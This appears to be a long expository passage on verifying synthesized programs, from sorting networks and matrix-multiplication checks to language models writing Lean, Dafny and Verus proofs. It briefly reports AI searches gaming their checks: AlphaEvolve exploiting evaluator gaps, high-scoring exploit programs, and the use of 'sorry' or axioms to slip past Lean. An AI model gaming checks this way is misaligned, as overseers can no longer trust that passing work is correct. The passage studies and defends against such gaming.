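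Verifying every program did not seem to make the runs longer. Błądek and colleagues think this is because the solver can quickly refute very bad programs. The average check took between 0.03 and 0.35 seconds, depending on the version, although some checks took up to 30 seconds.

The experiments also included 13 string tasks, such as extracting a first name or reformatting a phone number. Average success rates ranged from 54% to 82%. The q = 0.75 setting again did well, but most differences between versions were not statistically significant.

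The exact synthesis tools CVC4 and EUSolver solved every integer task. CVC4 took less than 0.01 seconds on average and EUSolver took 0.4 seconds, while an evolutionary run could take up to an hour. On the string tasks, however, CVC4 solved only 2 of 13, and EUSolver couldn't read the specifications.

CDGP's programs were also shorter when the function had many inputs. The exact tools' programs grew almost exponentially with the number of inputs, while CDGP's grew closer to linearly. To count the positive numbers among a and b, one CDGP run found a program that adds 1 for each positive input. EUSolver's program checked the cases separately, returning 0 if neither input was positive, 2 if both were, and 1 otherwise. CDGP simplifies its final programs with Z3, which may explain part of the difference in average size, but both programs in this example had been simplified the same way.

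### Combining sampled scores and proofs for controllers

In all these systems except Katz and Peled's, the tests alone determine how well a wrong program scores. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, also give partial credit for what the solver has proved. They search for controllers, which are formulas that set the input to a physical system such as a pendulum. The system must reach a goal region without leaving a safe region.

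The search evolves each controller together with a second formula, which serves as evidence that the controller works. This formula assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or less at every starting state, be positive on the boundary of the safe region, and keep falling until the system reaches the goal. The system then can't cross the boundary, because the number would have to rise, and it can't stay away from the goal forever.

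Verdier and Mazo turn these requirements into six conditions. For each one, a candidate gets a sampled score between 0 and 1, based on how badly it violates the condition at a finite set of states. It gets another point if the solver proves the condition for all states. The search adds up the scores and points for all six conditions and divides by 12. Later conditions count for less until the candidate satisfies the earlier ones on all sampled states.

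A candidate that satisfies all six conditions on the samples but has none proved scores 0.5. It scores 0.83 with four proved and 1 only with all six proved. The solver runs only on candidates with a perfect sampled score, and its counterexamples become new sample states.

The solver, dReal, handles formulas over real numbers, for which no method can decide every case exactly. It either proves that no violation exists or reports that one would exist if the condition were tightened by a small amount δ. Its proofs are reliable, but it can reject a true condition. For example, if a quantity must never exceed 0, its highest value is −0.0005 and δ is 0.001, dReal may report a violation even though the condition holds. Verdier and Mazo therefore require a safety margin of at least δ when they score the samples, so that the search favours candidates dReal can verify.

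### Where to put the exact check

A search can run the exact check on every candidate, on candidates that pass all or most tests, or only once at the end. If the verifier is sound and the search returns only proven programs, none of these choices can produce a false positive. They differ in how much computation they need and how often the search returns a program.

Checking every candidate is practical when the solver is fast and the search generates few programs. At 0.03 seconds per check, a CDGP generation of 500 programs takes 15 seconds. STOKE could test 28 million candidates in half an hour, but validating them all at its rate of 100 a second would take about 78 hours. The extra time would be worthwhile only if the additional counterexamples improved the search enormously, and Schkufza and colleagues found that a few were enough.

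Checking only candidates that pass all tests saves most of this time, and it still finds every correct program the search generates, provided the tests are right and the solver can complete the proof. But the search then gets new tests only when a candidate passes all the old ones. A lower threshold, such as 0.75, adds tests earlier but uses more solver time.

Verifying a single program at the end requires the least computation, but the result comes too late to guide the search. In the earlier example with 10 correct and 368 wrong survivors, a system that verified one survivor chosen at random would have a 97% chance of returning nothing. Verifying all 378 would find the correct ones and take a little over two minutes, at 0.35 seconds each.

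If all the surviving programs are wrong, the final check rejects them and the system returns no program. This is safer than returning a wrong one, but the search has used its whole budget. This outcome is most likely when the tests are misleading, because the search then keeps improving programs with the same fault. In three of the evolutionary runs that Oved and colleagues examined, all the high-scoring programs were exploits, so even a perfect final check would have rejected them all.

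The rejected programs can still be useful if the verifier returns counterexamples. Someone can add these to the tests and search again, but by then an entire search has run without them. STOKE or CDGP would have added a counterexample during that search, the first time a wrong program passed all the tests.

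## When can a finite set of checks settle correctness?

The searches described so far use tests to rank candidates and a solver or a proof to decide whether to accept them. For some problems, a finite set of tests is enough for both. The simplest case is a function with few inputs, such as the 8-bit average, where a loop can try every pair. Other problems have infinitely many inputs, but the structure of the program guarantees that if it passes a few well-chosen tests, it is correct on every input.

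### Sorting networks

A sorting network sorts a fixed number of values with a series of comparators that is the same for every input. Each value travels along a wire. A comparator connects two wires and puts the smaller value on the upper wire and the larger on the lower one. Eight different numbers can arrive in 8! = 40,320 orders, and a tester could try each one.

The 0–1 principle states that if a network sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s, it sorts every sequence. Verifying an eight-wire network therefore requires checking only the 2^8 = 256 sequences of 0s and 1s.

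The proof uses order-preserving functions f, meaning f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. If a comparator receives f(x) and f(y) instead of x and y, it outputs f of the smaller value and f of the larger one. The same argument applies to each comparator in turn, so if a network turns the sequence a into b, it turns f(a) into f(b).

Suppose the network fails on some sequence a and leaves a larger value above a smaller value u. Let f turn every number up to u into 0 and every larger number into 1. The network then turns the 0–1 sequence f(a) into one with a 1 above a 0, so it fails on f(a) too. Therefore, a network that passes all the 0–1 tests sorts every input.

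For example, a faulty network for three values might compare wires 1 and 2, then wires 2 and 3, and stop. It turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 1, 3), which is not sorted. Replacing 1 with 0 and the larger numbers with 1 in that input gives the test (1, 1, 0), which the network also fails to sort, returning (1, 0, 1).

The number of tests still doubles with each extra wire. Sixteen wires need 65,536 tests, compared with about 21 trillion possible input orders, but 64 wires would need 2^64 tests. Checking a sorting network is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every large network.

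The principle also applies only to programs built from comparators. A program could count the 1s in its input and write out the right number of 0s followed by the right number of 1s. It would pass all 256 tests but couldn't sort any other numbers.

### Short sorting programs

DeepMind's AlphaDev builds sorting programs one machine instruction at a time, using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program in the comparison. The LLVM compiler project added routines based on AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five numbers to its standard C++ library.

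These programs compare numbers and copy them, sometimes only if a comparison had a certain result. This gives them more freedom than a sorting network has, so 0–1 tests are not enough. For example, a program could reverse the input when a < b and b < c, and sort correctly otherwise. Both conditions hold only if all three values are different, so the program passes all eight 0–1 tests but fails on (1, 2, 3).

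An exact test set needs one input for each ordering pattern, including ties. Two inputs with the same pattern give the same result in every comparison, so the program moves their numbers in the same way. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, counts 13 patterns for three numbers. All three numbers differ in six patterns, exactly two are equal in another six, and all three are equal in one.

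Testing only different numbers would miss some errors. Suppose a program checks whether a < b, whether b < c and whether c < a. All three are false only when the numbers are equal. If the program's only mistake is in that case, such as writing three zeros, it still passes all six tests with different numbers.

| Numbers to sort | 0–1 sequences | Orders of different numbers | Patterns including ties |
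|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

A computer can quickly run even the largest of these sets. AlphaDev's reward combined a score for correct outputs with one for speed or length. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the test inputs for sorting three numbers were all combinations of sequences of three elements. This description leaves open whether they included ties. Mankowitz and colleagues also released the final programs for three to eight numbers, with tests that they describe as exhaustive. If such tests cover every pattern, a perfect score proves that the program is correct, and the search needs no separate verifier.

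Testing the whole program also allows shortcuts that would be wrong on their own. One step in a standard sorting network for three values finds the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's program finds only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because an earlier comparator ensures that B is no larger than C.

AlphaDev's tests could not prove correctness for every task. For a routine that decodes integers stored in a variable number of bytes, the reward used 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases. The resulting program was about three times as fast as the human version. Its correct answers on those 80 inputs don't prove that it decodes every valid input correctly.

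### Is there a shorter program?

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Their proof was a brute-force search that covered about 10^32 programs and took more than three days, even with rules for skipping some of them. Neri disproved the claim with a 14-instruction program. That program contains a loop, so Neri also published a 15-instruction program without one, in case the claim covered only programs that run straight through.

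The brute-force search may not have covered these kinds of programs. In the AlphaDev experiments, a program could read and write each memory location only once, while Neri's 14-instruction program reads the third number from memory more than once. An exhaustive search can rule out a shorter program only among the programs it covers.

Neri's 15-instruction program also seems to have a fault that the 13 patterns can miss. The function is declared for signed integers, but the program compares them using the processor's carry flag, which reflects unsigned order. A signed −1 then counts as the largest possible number, so the published code would turn (1, −1, 5) into (1, 5, −1). If the test inputs contain no negative numbers, the program passes all 13 patterns. Those tests settle correctness only if the program's comparisons use the intended order. The 14-instruction program uses signed comparisons,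 so it still disproves the claim.

Instruction count is also only a proxy for speed. Neri wrote a simple C++ version that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program. In Neri's benchmarks, AlphaDev's program took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long as the C++ version.

A more reliable proof of minimum size exists for sorting networks. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) shows that a network for 11 values needs at least 35 comparators. The search it reports took almost five hours and produced 93 GiB of data, which another program used to make a certificate. A separate checker verified the certificate, and a machine-checked proof shows that this checker is correct. The result therefore doesn't depend on the search program being free of errors.

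### Matrix multiplication

Two matrices can contain any numbers, but a finite comparison can still prove that a method for multiplying them is right. The usual method for 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and Strassen's takes seven. Two of Strassen's products are

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂,

where a and b stand for the entries of the two matrices. Adding them gives

a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂,

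which is the top right entry of the result. The terms with a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, and this happens whatever numbers the matrices contain.

Every method of this type computes several products, each multiplying a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each output entry is a weighted sum of these products. Expanding the products gives each output entry as a sum of terms aᵢbⱼ with fixed coefficients. Both input matrices and the output have four entries each, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 coefficients. In a correct method, eight of them are 1 and the rest are 0.

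The three-dimensional array of correct coefficients is called the matrix multiplication tensor. If r numbers the multiplications and u, v and w are the weights, the method is correct when

Σᵣ uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wᵣₖ = Tᵢⱼₖ

for every i, j and k, where T is the tensor. A computer can check all 64 equations with whole-number arithmetic. If they all hold, the method computes the same formula as ordinary multiplication, so it is right for every pair of matrices. If one fails, setting aᵢ and bⱼ to 1 and every other entry to 0 gives a counterexample. For 4 × 4 matrices there are 4,096 equations.

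DeepMind's AlphaTensor uses this kind of check. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (Liu, 2026) describes the system as using reinforcement learning to propose multiplication schemes and exact algebra to verify them. A scheme passes the comparison if and only if it is correct, so the search can try any number of proposals without risking a false positive.

The comparison must use the same arithmetic as the finished method. A coefficient of 2 where the tensor has 0 is an error in ordinary arithmetic but not in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0.

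### Random tests for polynomials

Comparing coefficients can take too long when a short formula expands into many terms. The product (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)…(x₅₀ + 1) has 2^50 terms when multiplied out, more than a quadrillion, but evaluating it takes 50 additions and 49 multiplications. A program can instead check whether two such formulas are equal by evaluating both at random points.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of error when a program tests whether a polynomial is identically zero by evaluating it at a random point. If the program draws each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of S. With one variable, this follows because the polynomial has at most d roots. The program can compare two polynomials by applying the test to their difference.

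For example, a search might propose x² + y² as a formula for (x + y)². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2 and is zero only if x or y is zero. If the program draws each at random from the integers 0 to 99, the wrong formula passes a check with probability 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, just below the limit of 2/100.

Drawing test inputs from a larger set makes the risk much smaller. Arithmetic modulo the prime 2^31 − 1 allows about 2.1 billion values. If the difference has degree at most 10, a wrong formula passes one random test with probability at most 10/(2^31 − 1), or about 1 in 215 million, and two independent tests with probability at most about 1 in 46 quadrillion.

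A wrong program can easily pass ordinary random tests, because its error rate can be close to zero, as with the average function that fails only on (255, 255). Two different polynomials of low degree, however, disagree at almost every point of a large set, so any wrong candidate will probably fail a random test. For a fixed list of a million candidates of degree at most 10, the chance that any wrong one passes two random tests is at most about 1 in 46 billion. If a search has adapted its candidates to the test points, the final check needs new random points.

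The tester must know a limit on the degree, because a nonzero polynomial of very high degree can be zero at almost every point. If the test uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, at least one coefficient of the difference must also not be divisible by p, because a difference such as px is zero modulo p for every x.

Testing two polynomials on a fixed set of points can prove that they are equal. If their difference has degree at most d in each of n variables and is zero on a grid with d + 1 values for each variable, it is zero everywhere. With two variables and degree 2 in each, the grid has nine points. But with ten variables and degree 10 in each, it has 11^10 points, about 26 billion, so a few random tests are often more practical.

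*Mirage* (2024) uses random tests in a superoptimiser for tensor programs, which are calculations on large arrays of numbers. The system runs the original program and the candidate on the same random inputs, using arithmetic modulo a prime, and compares the outputs. Some programs contain exponentials, which aren't polynomials, so the system uses a second prime for values inside exponents. Equivalent programs always pass, but a wrong program could also pass by chance.

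Another superoptimiser supports both random tests and a formal verifier, and uses the verifier by default. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) explains that the verifier needs a new mathematical rule for each new operation. Random tests don't need those rules, but running them on the CPU was too slow for that system. Passing them is strong evidence of equivalence but doesn't prove it.

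### One object or a program for every size

A search can look for a single object, such as an arrangement of 11 circles, or for a program that constructs an arrangement for any number of circles. The single object is usually much easier to check.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In the paper's "search mode", each candidate is a program that searches for a good object for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. Nobody has to verify the program, because the evaluator can check the object directly, as in the geometry tasks that Oved and colleagues studied.

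The search can also make an object easier to check by supplying evidence with it. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for graphs with a large independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. Finding the largest such set can take exponential time, so the search had to return a set with each graph. The evaluator then only had to check that no edge joined two members of the set and that the graph met the other conditions. One of the graphs has 163 vertices, 74 of which form an independent set.

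Checking the object directly doesn't help if the check covers only part of a condition. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps. In one example, a condition such as a function being positive had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at separate points. The function cos(20πx), for instance, would pass a test for positivity at multiples of 0.1, where it equals 1, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

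A finer grid makes this harder to exploit but still can't prove that a function is positive between grid points. A limit on the function's slope makes such a proof possible. If the slope is never steeper than 3 and the grid points are 0.1 apart, the value can fall by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 between a grid point and the nearest midpoint. A value above 0.15 at every grid point therefore proves that the function is positive throughout the range. The slope of cos(20πx) reaches about 63, so the same proof would require grid values above about 3.1, but the function never exceeds 1.

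If a program must work for every size, no finite list of tested sizes can cover them all. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41². Testing the first 40 values would reveal no error. Without further structure, the program's correctness on untested sizes remains a conjecture.

Thirteen tests can settle whether a program that only compares and copies three numbers sorts them correctly, but they can't settle whether a program correctly sorts lists of any length. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) describes a search for fast sorting programs with loops. Several programs passed all the training examples within a limit on the number of loop steps, but none passed every larger test, with lists of up to 100,001 elements, under the same limit.

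Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve to look for general procedures for three open problems. The test sets were fixed during each run and included difficult cases. The evaluator also randomly relabelled or rearranged each case several times and typically kept the worst score, or one close to it, so that a program couldn't do well by relying on particular labels. Between runs, Bérczi improved the tests and closed loopholes in the scoring. Even with these precautions, Bérczi presents the results as conjectures.

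### From tested primes to a proof

The finite-field Kakeya problem shows what it takes to turn such a conjecture into a theorem. In three dimensions, the space has p³ points, whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find the smallest one. A computer can check a proposed set for any one prime by looking for a line in each of the p² + p + 1 directions, but the mathematical question concerns infinitely many primes.

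Georgiev and colleagues therefore used what they call generalizer mode, in which a candidate program has to build a set for any prime it receives. They tested each program on many large primes and scored it by the average size of its sets relative to the whole space. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found several constructions. One has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms but left an unspecified multiple of p, so the improvement is small.

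Georgiev and colleagues first gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size of the set and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. They then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. The comparison could have exposed a mistake, but agreement on those primes was only evidence that the formula was correct. Another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Once Lean had checked the proof, the result no longer depended on the tested primes or on the systems that had helped to find it.

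The same method was less successful in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction whose size Deep Think could describe only approximately, with an error that grows like p^(3/2). Without an exact formula, Georgiev and colleagues couldn't compare predicted and actual sizes for particular primes. The proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. Both this proof and the one for a similar construction in five dimensions cover infinitely many primes, but the researchers checked them only by hand.

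Another way to cover every input size is to search only among programs that are always correct. Liu searched for better gap sequences for Shellsort, which first sorts elements far apart in a list and then uses smaller and smaller gaps. Every candidate ended with a gap of 1, which is enough on its own to sort the list. The choice of sequence therefore affected only speed, so the tests didn't have to check correctness.

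The speed still had to be proved for lists of every length. Liu tested lists of up to 100 million elements, but the paper notes that testing a long initial part of a sequence "cannot certify its infinite tail". To prove a limit on the worst-case time, Liu added gaps to the sequence, all larger than 10^1000. The extended sequence behaves identically to the tested one on any list that could exist in practice. The proof appears in a recent preprint.

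### Searching for a faster checker

A finite check can be exact but too slow to use on every candidate. Nagda and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how hard it is to divide a graph's vertices into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. They wanted to prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the best division.

The proof uses a gadget, a small fixed graph that represents one equation. Replacing each equation in a problem already known to be hard with a copy of a gadget produces a graph that is hard to divide well. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem. The argument works for any number of equations, so checking a few gadgets is enough to prove a result about graphs of every size.

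To score a gadget, the verifier has to consider every way of assigning its vertices to the four groups. The final gadget has 19 vertices, so there are 4^19 (about 275 billion) assignments. Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to search for a faster verifier as well. They tested each candidate verifier on graphs from 20 random models and rewarded it for the size of the graphs it could handle in one second on average.

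Speed was another proxy score, because a verifier could become faster by giving wrong answers. Nagda and colleagues compared each verifier's answers with known ones and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either check alone let incorrect verifiers through, but the two together were enough, according to human inspection of the results. Brute force was too slow to provide the known answers for large graphs, so they came from earlier evolved verifiers that had passed these checks.

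For gadgets with 19 vertices, the final verifier was 10,000 times as fast as a compiled brute-force version. It skipped large groups of assignments that could not affect the result. It still took about a second to score one gadget. At the same ratio, the brute-force version would take nearly three hours, which is too long for a search but acceptable for checking the final gadget.

Nagda and colleagues ran a brute-force check on the final gadgets, so the correctness of their theorems doesn't depend on the fast, evolved verifiers. If a fast verifier had scored a bad gadget too highly, the brute-force check would have exposed the error. It could not have recovered a good gadget that was scored too low, because the search would already have discarded it. Such errors would make the theorem weaker than it could have been, but not false.

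With the verified gadget, Nagda and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.987 of the best division into four groups. The previous limit was 0.9883. For three groups, they proved a limit of 0.9649, the best found with gadgets, but a different kind of proof had already established a stronger limit of about 0.941.

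## Can language models supply programs together with proofs?

Most programs have too many inputs to test one by one, and no special structure that would let a few tests show they are correct. They need a proof, which until recently an expert had to write. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 person-years for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Language models can now write many shorter proofs, and a checker can reject the invalid ones.

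*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this task, which is called verified code generation. The model receives a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the inputs to the output. It must write a program and a certificate that lets a verifier establish that the program stops with a correct output on every permitted input. In Lean, the certificate is a machine-readable proof. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, it consists of code annotations, which the tool turns into formulas for an SMT solver. If the verifier reports an error, the model revises its work and tries again.

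### A loop with its proof

The function below adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It adapts an example from *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and uses Verus notation, but with integers of unlimited size to keep it simple.

```
fn sum_to(n: int) -> (result: int)
    requires n >= 0
    ensures result == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
    let mut i = 0;
    let mut total = 0;
    while i < n
        invariant total == i * (i + 1) / 2, i <= n
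        decreases n - i
    {
        i = i + 1;
        total = total + i;
    }
    total
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The solver uses the two loop invariants to prove the postcondition in three steps:

1. **Before the loop**, i and total are both 0, so the first invariant holds. The second holds because n is at least 0.
2. **During each pass**, i rises by 1 and the program adds the new i to the total. If the total was i(i + 1)/2 before, it is now i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the new i. The pass starts only if i < n, so the new i is at most n.
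3. **After the loop**, i is at least n, because the loop has stopped, and at most n, by the second invariant. So i equals n, and the total is n(n + 1)/2.

The `decreases` line shows that the loop stops, because n − i falls by 1 in each pass and never goes below 0. The proof doesn't depend on a particular n, so it covers every n the precondition allows. With 8-bit machine integers, the total would overflow at n = 23, so the precondition would also have to limit n to at most 22.

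Without the invariant i ≤ n, the proof fails even though the program is still correct. The solver then has to consider states such as n = 3, i = 5 and total = 15. This state satisfies the first invariant and ends the loop, but the right answer for n = 3 is 6. The program never reaches this state, but the remaining annotations don't rule it out.

The way a program is written can also make its proof harder. Li and colleagues compare two programs that find the largest number in a list. One takes the larger of the first number and the maximum of the rest, and its proof follows the same steps. The other goes through the list and keeps a running maximum, which is not part of the specification. Its proof first needs a more general statement that covers every possible starting value of that maximum. Li and colleagues therefore had the model plan the program and the proof together before writing either.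 Across three benchmarks and four models, this approach solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler methods.

### Retrying until the checker accepts

When a model resamples programs until one passes the tests, false positives limit accuracy. A sound checker removes this limit because it never accepts a program that violates the specification, however many it checks, although the specification may be too weak.

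If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing a program with a complete proof, there is still a 36% chance that 50 attempts all fail. More attempts don't help if the model cannot find the proof at all.

Feedback is also safer with proofs than with tests. A search that learns from its test results can end up fitting the tests, so passing them becomes weaker evidence that the program is correct. A valid proof is equally good whether it was found on the first try or after 50 error messages.

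This guarantee requires the system to check the whole submission. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, or assume a statement without proof by declaring it an axiom. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) rejected any submission that used these or several other known ways around the checker.

### Programs that pass tests but have no proof

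Verina is a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, 108 basic and 81 advanced. Each task comes with a precondition, a postcondition, tests, and a reference program with its proof. Amrollahi and colleagues used it to measure how often a model can prove its own program right or wrong. They also used VeriBench, a set of 153 Lean tasks that includes versions of HumanEval problems, functions from Python's standard library and security tasks.

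Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program per task from the specification, without seeing the reference program. Each program then ended in one of five categories:

- **Pipeline failure:** the code did not pass Lean's type checker, even after up to three retries.
- **Bug caught by tests:** the code passed the type checker but failed a test.
- **Confirmed correct:** the code passed the tests, and the model proved it correct within 50 attempts.
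- **Confirmed false positive:** the code passed the tests, but the model failed to prove it correct and then proved, within another 50 attempts, that it violates the specification on some permitted input.
- **Prover-limited:** the code passed the tests, but the model found neither proof.

After each failed attempt, the model received Lean's error message.

| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
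|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline failure | 37 (19.6%) | 45 (23.8%) | 32 (20.9%) | 57 (37.3%) |
| Bug caught by tests | 10 (5.3%) | 8 (4.2%) | 61 (39.9%) | 52 (34.0%) |
| Confirmed correct | 29 (15.3%) | 35 (18.5%) | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Confirmed false positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prover-limited | 113 (59.8%) | 101 (53.4%) | 59 (38.6%) | 43 (28.1%) |

Among the programs that passed Verina's tests, Opus 4.6 proved 20% correct and GPT-5.1 proved 26%. On VeriBench, each model proved only one.

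These figures measure missing evidence, not the error rate of the tests. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the prover-limited programs are probably correct, and they found no errors in the ones they inspected. But the lack of confirmed false positives doesn't show that every program was right. To disprove a program, the model had to guess an input that made it fail, with no tool to search for one, and then prove the failure in Lean. A program that fails only on rare inputs could easily have stayed in the prover-limited group.

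### The same tasks with better tools

Later results on Verina are much higher. Yao's master's thesis at MIT used all 189 Verina tasks and 234 others from the vericoding benchmark, which has more than 12,000 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. At the benchmark's release in 2025, Lean was the hardest of the three, with a success rate of 27%. Success rates differed widely between languages even on similar tasks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 76.4% of 157 tasks from Verina in Dafny but only 30.7% in Verus.

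Yao tested GPT-5.4 on the Lean tasks in two setups. In the first, the model had its reasoning mode switched off and got five tries. Each retry started a new conversation that contained only the task, the last failed code and the error messages. In the second setup, the model had reasoning switched on, kept the whole conversation, and could search Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems. This setup limited the number of calls to the model, which could use each call to search or to submit code.

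| Tasks | Five tries, no reasoning or search | 10 calls with reasoning and search | 50 calls with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina (189) | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| Tasks translated from Verus (172) | 33.1% | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers (62) | 9.7% | 19.4% | 87.1% |
| All (423) | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored 21.7% on Verina in the first setup, close to the 15% and 19% that Amrollahi and colleagues found with older models. Most of the later improvement therefore seems to come from the setup and the larger budget. Yao changed reasoning, memory and search together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. GPT-5.4 could also rewrite its program to make the proof easier, while the models in the earlier experiment had to prove a finished program correct.

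The number of calls mattered most on the large-number tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 62 within 20 calls and 42 within 30. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, gained much less from the same budget, solving 8 of these tasks within 10 calls and only 11 within 50.

Agents can also start from a correct program and look for a faster one, as a superoptimiser does. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that write a replacement for a Lean function and prove that the two are equivalent. The replacement can use a new algorithm or store the data in a different form. The agents produced verified improvements for 156 of Verina's 189 programs.

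### When the model must also write the specification

Verina's program and proof tasks include a formal specification, but users often have only a description in ordinary language. CLEVER, which Thakur and colleagues built from 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems, starts from such a description. The model first turns it into a Lean specification and proves that specification equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the hidden specification.

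The human-written specifications are designed not to reveal the program. For example, the specification for adding x and y requires that the result minus x minus y equal 0. Thakur and colleagues tested several systems in 2025 with 600 seconds per task, and none solved more than one of the 161 tasks. The only task any of them solved was this addition task.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested newer agents on CLEVER with different time limits. Claude Opus 4.6 solved up to 59 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 56, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 solved 35. Much of the remaining gap came from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings.

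Of the 78 tasks with a sound specification and no other defect, GPT-5.4 wrote a proven program for 72 and Opus 4.6 for 70. Sosso and colleagues also report that Opus 4.6 completed 96.2% of 157 usable tasks when it was allowed to prove its program against its own specification. That figure is less certain because the agent judged whether its specification was a reasonable reading of the description, and the researchers checked those judgements by inspection, not by proof.

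### Larger programs

All these tasks require only a single, fairly short function. *Vero* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 43 multi-module Lean projects, where an agent must write the code and proofs for a whole project. The best agent completed 27 projects, and 10 of the other 16 were not completed by any agent. The best agent satisfied more than 80% of the individual specifications, but it failed on whole projects because it didn't find invariants that several modules need, build up a set of reusable theorems, or keep all the parts consistent.

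Results on another repository-scale benchmark, VeriSoftBench, are higher. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved all tasks in a 100-task subset when allowed several attempts at each. The software around the model still made a large difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort solved 100 tasks through one coding tool and 70 through another.

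### Repairing a proof with counterexamples

In CEGIS, a counterexample is an input on which the program is wrong. But when a proof fails, the program may be correct and the annotations too weak. A counterexample can then be a state that the annotations allow but the program never reaches, such as n = 3, i = 5 and total = 15 in the loop above. A model given these values can infer that the invariant must exclude i > n.

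Verus rarely supplies such states in a readable form. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. Verus turned the program's failed proof into a solver query of 7,083 lines. The solver returned `unknown` and produced a log of 3,130 lines, in which most names had no clear connection to the program.

The ExVerus system has the language model write a much shorter query about the condition that failed. The query keeps the program's variable names and may simplify the problem, for example by fixing the length of the list at two. In the example, the solver quickly returned a position of 1, a running maximum of 0 and a list containing −1 twice.

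The model might write the query incorrectly, so ExVerus checks counterexamples to loop invariants. It puts the values into a copy of the loop body and runs Verus to confirm that the invariant fails where expected. The model then classifies the invariant as either false and in need of replacement, or true but too weak. It writes several revised proofs, and ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most counterexamples. This can repeat up to ten times. A bad counterexample may waste a round, but it can't lead to a false proof, because Verus still checks the result.

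Yang and colleagues tested ExVerus on 309 tasks that provided the program and specification but not the proof. They compared it with AutoVerus, an earlier system with hand-written repair instructions, and with a plain loop that gave the model each error message and prompted it for a correction. They also ran a reduced version of ExVerus that produced counterexamples but didn't check them or use the specialised repair steps. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the published percentages converted to numbers of tasks.

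| Source of tasks | AutoVerus | Plain retries | Reduced ExVerus | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench (146) | 110 | 122 | 124 | 129 |
| DafnyBench (67) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
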